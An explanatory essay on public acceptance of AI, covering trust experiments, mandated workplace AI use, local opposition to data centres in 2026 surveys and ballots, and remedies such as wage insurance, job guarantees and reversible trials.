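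The experiment also measured trust in police and companies that used other new tools, partly to check for status quo bias. Mindfulness training hardly changed trust, so people were not objecting to everything new. But training staff about implicit bias lowered trust in companies by 0.46 points, slightly more than AI did. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people rated an institution's leaders, not a service they had used. Still, a law requiring every police force to use AI could reduce trust in the police even if the AI made fewer mistakes than officers.

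A right to a human alternative would help people who object. No study seems to have measured how many would choose a human if a hospital or benefits office offered the option. The closest evidence is the University of Texas survey, in which three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car.

Keeping a human alternative doesn't have to cancel the savings from AI. Suppose a benefits office handles 100 calls, each costing 1 with AI and 6 with a person. Using AI for every call would cost 100 instead of 600, saving 500. If 20 callers ask for a person, the total is 80 + 120 = 200, so the office still saves 400. It would save less if staff spent much of the day waiting for calls.

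### Why high use does not show consent

If patients have no easy alternative to a hospital's AI booking system, high use is not good evidence that they accept it.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients prefer the AI, 20 prefer a receptionist, and 60 take whichever the hospital offers first. Then 80 patients use the AI if it is the default and 20 use it if the receptionist is, although their preferences are the same in both cases. If the AI is the default and reaching a receptionist takes forty minutes on hold, half of the 20 who want one might give up, which would raise use of the AI from 80 to 90. The hospital would learn more about patients' preferences by asking every patient to choose. It could also set the default at random, and the 60-point gap in AI use between the two groups would show how many patients follow the default.

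Adoption at work is just as hard to interpret, since staff may use a tool because their employer bought it. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of generative AI in workplaces, notes that vendor pressure has led corporate IT departments to adopt these tools widely, although the promised efficiency gains have been halting.

Some employers require their staff to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, and threatened people who repeatedly fell short with a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. Another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April, and 9.1% in May.

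Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Repeated or off-task queries made up 31% of the total, and activity surged as each month's deadline approached. Without these details, the query counts would have made the assistant look popular.

In July the company lowered the target to 100. Some branches applied the change months later than others, which allowed Gong and colleagues to compare them. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, and about 90% of that fall was in repeated or off-task queries. The number of new, work-related queries hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7% more.

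The mandate got many employees to try a tool they had ignored, so it may have overcome some inertia. But the company never dropped the requirement altogether, so nobody knows how many would have kept using the tool by choice.

### The case for moving fast and the case against

Rapid deployment brings benefits sooner, which matters most to people who are ill or poor now. Its supporters also expect people to view AI more favorably once they have used it. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on its June and July 2026 survey, found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of those who used it most. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and income. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it,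 and workers who had an algorithm as their boss did not become more supportive of algorithms in government.

Early limits may also protect incumbents. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue, while a start-up may have to close. A rule requiring a professional to approve every AI decision also guarantees work for that profession. Such rules may still be good, but the people who benefit from them have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

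One argument against rapid deployment is that the losses often fall on identifiable groups, such as translators, even if no single translator knows whether she will be among the losers. Customers may gain more in total yet barely notice the lower price, while a translator who loses her occupation may never recover her income.

A fast release can also settle the question before anyone votes on it. Suppose replacing a town's benefits staff with AI saves 10 a year but worsens the service by an amount residents value at 12 a year, so they would have voted against it. The council goes ahead and dismisses the staff, and rebuilding the old service would cost 30. Keeping the AI leaves residents worse off by 2 a year, or 20 over the next ten years, which is less than the cost of rebuilding, so they now vote to keep it. The council could call the vote an endorsement, even though residents still think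 the old service was better and voted for the AI only because going back had become too expensive.

### Local opposition to data centres

Some Americans have voted directly on one part of the AI boom, the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. In November 2026, 41 local measures in 10 states proposed restrictions on building them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters decided against data centres in 40 of the 41 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas*, 2026).

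Opinion on data centres shifted quickly. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a November 2025 YouGov poll in which about 40% of people supported data centres in their area and 32% opposed them. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which repeated the same question, opposition rose from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in June–July, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Expectations of AI's overall impact stayed about the same.

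*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in July–August. The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. As with young people's growing concern about AI, changed beliefs explain such a sudden shift better than loss aversion does.

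A general dislike of local change does not explain the opposition either. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71% opposed a local data centre but only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant when asked similarly worded questions. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia survey that traced the opposition to anxiety about AI and distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government.

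Residents of northern Virginia are resisting new data centres even though the region has had them for many years, according to Zhang and Siddiki in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*. In Loudoun County, tax revenue from data centres has helped keep property taxes down, yet The Spokesman-Review reports a poll in which 51% of voters thought the buildings were making their tax bills worse. Either people have not noticed the benefit or they do not believe the officials who describe it.

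A town can have good reason to refuse a data centre even if the country needs one. Suppose the centre brings the country benefits worth 100, of which the town receives 1, and costs the town 30. The town would lose 29 by accepting, even though the country as a whole would gain 70. If every town refuses, nobody gets the benefits. The technology think tank ITIF makes a version of this argument in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, warning that blocking data centres would leave America with less investment and fewer opportunities. In the example, the developer could pay the town 35 and leave everyone better off.

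Paying residents to accept data centres has worked badly so far. When a developer offered $10,000 each to residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the residents compared the offer to a bribe, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). In a Heatmap poll of 2,500 registered voters in October 2026, a majority said they would refuse a local data centre at any price. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000.

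An earlier survey of about 3,200 adults, UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), found people more willing to bargain. Among those who did not already support a local data centre, the median price for accepting one was $10,000, although 22% would need more than $1 million. The survey described a tax rebate for every resident as part of a deal with local government, which may seem less like a bribe than the cash payment Heatmap described.

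Loss aversion raises the compensation a person would demand, but the amount remains finite. A resident who expects harm worth $5,000 would want $10,000 if their loss-aversion coefficient (λ) were 2, and $50,000 if it were 10. Someone who would refuse any sum must object for another reason, such as distrust or a belief that the decision should not be for sale.

### Remedies that reduce the loss

Compensation works better if it prevents a loss than if it adds a separate gain. Suppose a worker's pay falls from 100 to 40. If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2) and she counts a payment as a separate gain, she needs 120 to make up for losing 60. Wage insurance that restores her pay to 100 costs only 60, because it leaves her with no loss of income.

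*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of automation, draws a similar distinction between payments to displaced workers and a universal basic income. Suppose a worker has 100 with her job and 40 without it. If everyone receives a basic income of 20, she has 120 with the job and 60 without it, so she still loses 60 when she is laid off. The basic income makes her less poor but does not reduce her loss.

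Money can't replace everything people value in a job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. That fifth included similar shares of low-paid and high-paid workers. The question was about leaving by choice, so people who had lost their jobs to AI might want more money.

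A job guarantee would preserve some of what a cash payment leaves out, and it is more popular. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports a survey of 6,594 people from March 11, 2026, in which 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating good jobs for workers displaced by AI, 17% preferred direct income support, and 15% wanted neither. When asked to choose between priorities, 58% chose help for displaced workers even if it limited technology companies' profits, and 20% chose incentives for innovation. The innovation option also mentioned companies making profits "while eliminating jobs in the US", which probably put some people off.

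A reversible trial avoids making the loss permanent. Suppose a hospital tries an AI system for a year and pays 2 units to keep its old staff available. If the AI has a 40% chance of failing and rebuilding the team would cost 10 units, keeping the staff avoids an expected rebuilding cost of 4 units. A trial also gives people a real choice afterwards if the old service still exists when they decide.

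Gradual release limits the harm in a different way, by exposing fewer people at first. It also produces evidence, as the staggered change at the medical-device company did by accident. But a company that introduces AI one office at a time can still end up without the staff it would need to go back, so gradual release protects people only if someone can stop it.

None of this shows that the remedies would make people accept AI. Blue Rose Research measured support for the remedies themselves, and its experiments with campaign videos measured support for the Democratic Party. The closest experiment on jobs, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022), asked 932 people in five countries which of two algorithms to prohibit. The algorithms differed in their effects on unemployment and job creation and in whether they collected data with consent. Both economic and ethical features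 strongly affected people's choices, but no algorithm came with compensation or a guaranteed job. No experiment seems to have tested whether such offers, or a reversible trial, would make people more willing to accept AI at work.

Some evidence suggests that better terms reduce opposition to data centres. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found 57% opposition with no AI-specific rules and 38% with safety rules. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide construction bans softened when companies promised to cover electricity costs and reduce environmental harm. These are answers to hypothetical offers, and voters may be less receptive when a real developer makes the promise.

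That distrust extends to promises about jobs and income. In another Blue Rose Research survey, 56% of 2,716 respondents distrusted leaders who say AI's productivity will benefit everyone, and 36% trusted them. People would also doubt a promise to compensate workers later, and the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model would be right to doubt it. A law could instead make a company put the money for wage insurance into an independent fund before it dismisses anyone. The law could also end each trial automatically unless the people affected agreed to continue.
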